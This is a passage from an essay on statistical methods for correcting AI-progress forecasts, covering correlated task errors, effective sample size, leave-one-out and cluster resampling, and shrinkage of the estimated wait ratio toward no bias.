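Even if everyone agreed on the verdicts, the 32 tasks would not be independent. A better language model can complete several of them earlier than forecast, and one unsolved problem in robotics can delay several others.

To allow for this, let ρ (rho) be the average correlation between the errors of two tasks, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. If each log wait ratio has a spread of σ, the variance of the average of n of them is

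(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent tasks would give σ² divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 32 and ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size is 32/10.3, or about 3. The table shows how the effective sample size affects the uncertainty in r, assuming σ = 0.6 and exact dates for all 32 tasks.

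| Average correlation ρ | Effective sample size | 95% range: multiply r by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0.81 to 1.23 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 0.72 to 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.66 to 1.52 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.51 to 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.43 to 2.33 |

If the correlation between tasks is ρ = 0.3, the true r could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. With an estimate of 0.93, the corrected median could lie anywhere from 2033 to 2056. Collecting more tasks of the same kind would barely narrow this range, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ. Levermore expected to have about twice as much data by 2028, but going from 32 to 64 tasks at this correlation raises the effective sample size only from 3.1 to 3.2.

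Nobody has measured ρ for these tasks, and 0.3 may be too high. It is an average over all 496 pairs of tasks, including pairs with little in common, such as folding laundry and writing a novel. If the tasks instead formed four unrelated groups of eight, with a correlation of 0.6 inside each group, the average would be 0.14 and the effective sample size about 6. Grace and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023 the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, which also suggests that no single cause drives all the forecasts. But changes in researchers' opinions may be more or less correlated than their forecast errors.

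The ranges in the table are also too narrow because we have only yes-or-no verdicts for most of the tasks. By the usual statistical measure, the 32 verdicts carry about as much information as 14 exact dates would, even if the tasks are independent.

We can see the effect of shared causes by splitting the list. Eleven of the tasks consist mainly of producing text, conversation or code: three kinds of translation, phone banking, Python coding, factual questions, three other kinds of question answering or explanation, the essay and the novel.

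AI had reached five of these eleven tasks, which gives r = 0.63, and five of the other 21, which gives r = 1.18. Applying the first ratio to the 17-year wait puts the median at about 2036, and applying the second puts it at 2045. The overall figure of 0.93 depends on how many tasks of each kind the survey's organisers happened to include.

### The influence of one case

A leave-one-out test removes each case in turn and recalculates the estimate. If removing one case changes the estimate a lot, the estimate depends heavily on that case. When Costa used this test on his comparison of the two versions of METR's time horizon, the slope of 1.21 stayed between 1.13 and 1.28 whichever of the seven systems he removed.

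Wait ratios for AI forecasts can be much less stable. The AI Digest survey's five benchmarks have ratios of 0.96, 0.94, 0.7, about 0.55 and about 1.7, with a geometric mean of 0.90. Adding the ratio of 0.06 for the long-standing mathematical problem lowers the mean to 0.57, so a 17-year wait is corrected to 9.7 years instead of 15.3. The median is less sensitive and falls only from 0.94 to about 0.8.

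That ratio depends on a result mathematicians are still checking. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof about the equations of fluid flow and a version of it in Lean, a system that checks proofs by computer. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treats the problem as solved but describes the result as controversial. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported soon after the announcement that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted it.

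The ratio might still hold even if that proof fails. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, in November. If the Riemann proof is correct and counts as AI's own work, the ratio is 0.07. If both proofs fail and an accepted one arrives at the end of 2030, the ratio is 0.2 and the mean of the six is 0.70.

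The extreme case is a poor guide to the typical error, and dropping it makes the estimate steadier. But dropping it also removes the only evidence about forecasts with waits as long as those for AGI, since the other five questions had predicted waits of about a year.

Leave-one-out can also miss the influence of a group of similar cases, because removing one leaves the others in. The table shows the test for five ratios from Todd's review, with upper limits treated as exact values. Together, the five give r = 0.27. Most are early surprises, so they are more useful for illustrating the method than for measuring bias.

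| Forecast | Group | Wait ratio | r without this forecast | r without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing mathematical problem | Mathematics | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| FrontierMath at 94% | Mathematics | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro at 23% | Software | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| METR horizon of three hours | Software | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Revenue of $90 billion | Revenue | 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

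Removing single forecasts gives values of r between 0.22 and 0.40, but removing whole groups gives values between 0.20 and 0.50.

Resampling by cluster turns this idea into a range for r:

1. Sort the cases into groups that probably share a cause.
2. Draw as many groups as there are in the data, at random, allowing the same group to come up more than once.
3. Calculate r from all the cases in the groups drawn.
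4. Repeat many times and look at the spread of the results.

Resampling three groups gives only 27 possible draws, so we can check them all. Across these draws, r ranges from 0.11 to 0.70, and 25 of the 27 values lie between 0.16 and 0.55. That narrower range would correct a 17-year wait to between just under three years and just over nine. Three groups are too few for a reliable range, and resampling can't correct for the late events that are missing from the list.

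### Shrinking the ratio towards 1

When an estimate is this uncertain, a reader should usually apply only part of it. A simple shrinkage formula gives the fraction to apply.

Suppose our prior for ln r is centred on 0, meaning no bias, with a spread of τ (tau). The data then give an estimate x of ln r, with a standard error of se. The best compromise θ (theta) minimises

(θ − x)² / se² + θ² / τ²

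The first term penalises distance from the data and the second penalises distance from no bias. Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ = x × τ² / (τ² + se²)

so the weight on the data is τ²/(τ² + se²). It is close to 1 if the data are precise and close to 0 if they are noisy.

For example, suppose 32 tasks had given an observed r of 0.5. With σ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.3, the standard error is 0.34. If τ is 0.3, the weight is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.116) = 0.44. Multiplying ln 0.5 by 0.44 gives −0.30, so the corrected r is 0.74. The 17-year wait becomes 12.6 years instead of 8.5. A looser or tighter prior changes the result considerably:

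| Prior spread τ | Plausible r before the data (95%) | Weight on the data | Corrected r | Corrected wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.75 to 1.34 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 15.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 to 1.80 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 12.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.31 to 3.24 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 10.1 |

The correction remains uncertain even after shrinkage. With τ = 0.3, the 95% range for r after seeing the data is 0.47 to 1.15, so the true correction could be anything from a halving to a slight lengthening.

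The same weight shrinks the 2016 tasks' actual ratio of 0.93 to 0.97, which moves the 2042 date by about six months.

### Choosing the prior

A larger τ gives a larger correction, so a reader could choose τ to get the result they want. Basing τ on how much typical wait ratios vary between other sets of forecasts would limit this freedom. In the British government's data on project schedules, the median ratios for five kinds of project ran from 1.00 to 1.20, which suggests a τ of about 0.1. That τ would raise an observed ratio of 0.5 to 0.95, leaving almost no correction.

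Project planners control much of what they forecast, so typical errors may vary more in technology forecasts than in project forecasts. The ratios of 0.63 and 1.18 for the two parts of the 2016 list suggest a τ of about 0.35, or less after allowing for chance. A τ of 0.3 is therefore reasonable for AI, although it would be better to estimate τ from data other than the tasks whose forecasts it will be used to correct.

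Someone who already thinks AI forecasters underestimate the pace of progress could centre the prior on r = 0.8 instead of on no bias. With τ = 0.3, the observed ratio of 0.5 then becomes 0.65 instead of 0.74, and the wait is 11.1 years.

With so little data, the prior largely determines the answer. A prior with τ = 0.3 has the same influence as (0.6/0.3)² = 4 independent resolved questions, while the 32 tasks at ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to only about 3. It would take 36 independent questions to give the data a weight of 90%.

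Leaving out the prior still implies a value of τ. Ignoring past errors sets τ to zero, while using the raw ratio makes it infinite, which treats a typical ratio of 0.01 as no less plausible than a ratio near 1. A reader can at least choose τ before scoring the forecasts and show the result for several values.

Shrinkage can also correct too little if the bias is real and very large. If the true ratio is 0.2, for example, a bell-curve prior pulls the estimate too far towards 1. A prior with heavier tails would keep more of a large correction once the data supported it.

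### How many questions would be enough

To know r to within 20%, we need a 95% range that extends no further than a factor of 1.2 on either side. For n independent questions with exact dates, this requires

1.96 × σ / √n = ln 1.2

If the spread σ is 0.6, the number of resolved questions we need, n, is about 42. This number grows with the square of the spread, so we need about 116 if σ is 1. If σ is 0.6 but we have only yes-or-no verdicts as informative as those on the 2016 tasks, we need more than 90.

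Correlation quickly raises the number of questions needed. With σ = 0.6, we need about 70 questions if ρ = 0.01 and about 240 if ρ = 0.02. Above a correlation of about 0.024, no number of questions is enough, because the effective sample size can't reach the required 42.

More questions about the next language model would therefore add little information. Forecasters would need outcomes from different years that depend on different advances, in fields such as robotics, science and office work. If questions came in unrelated groups of eight, with a correlation of 0.6 inside each group, each group would provide as much information as about 1.5 independent questions, so we would need about 27 groups. Even then, the uncertainty in r alone would give a corrected wait of 17 years a 95% range of about 14 to 20 years.
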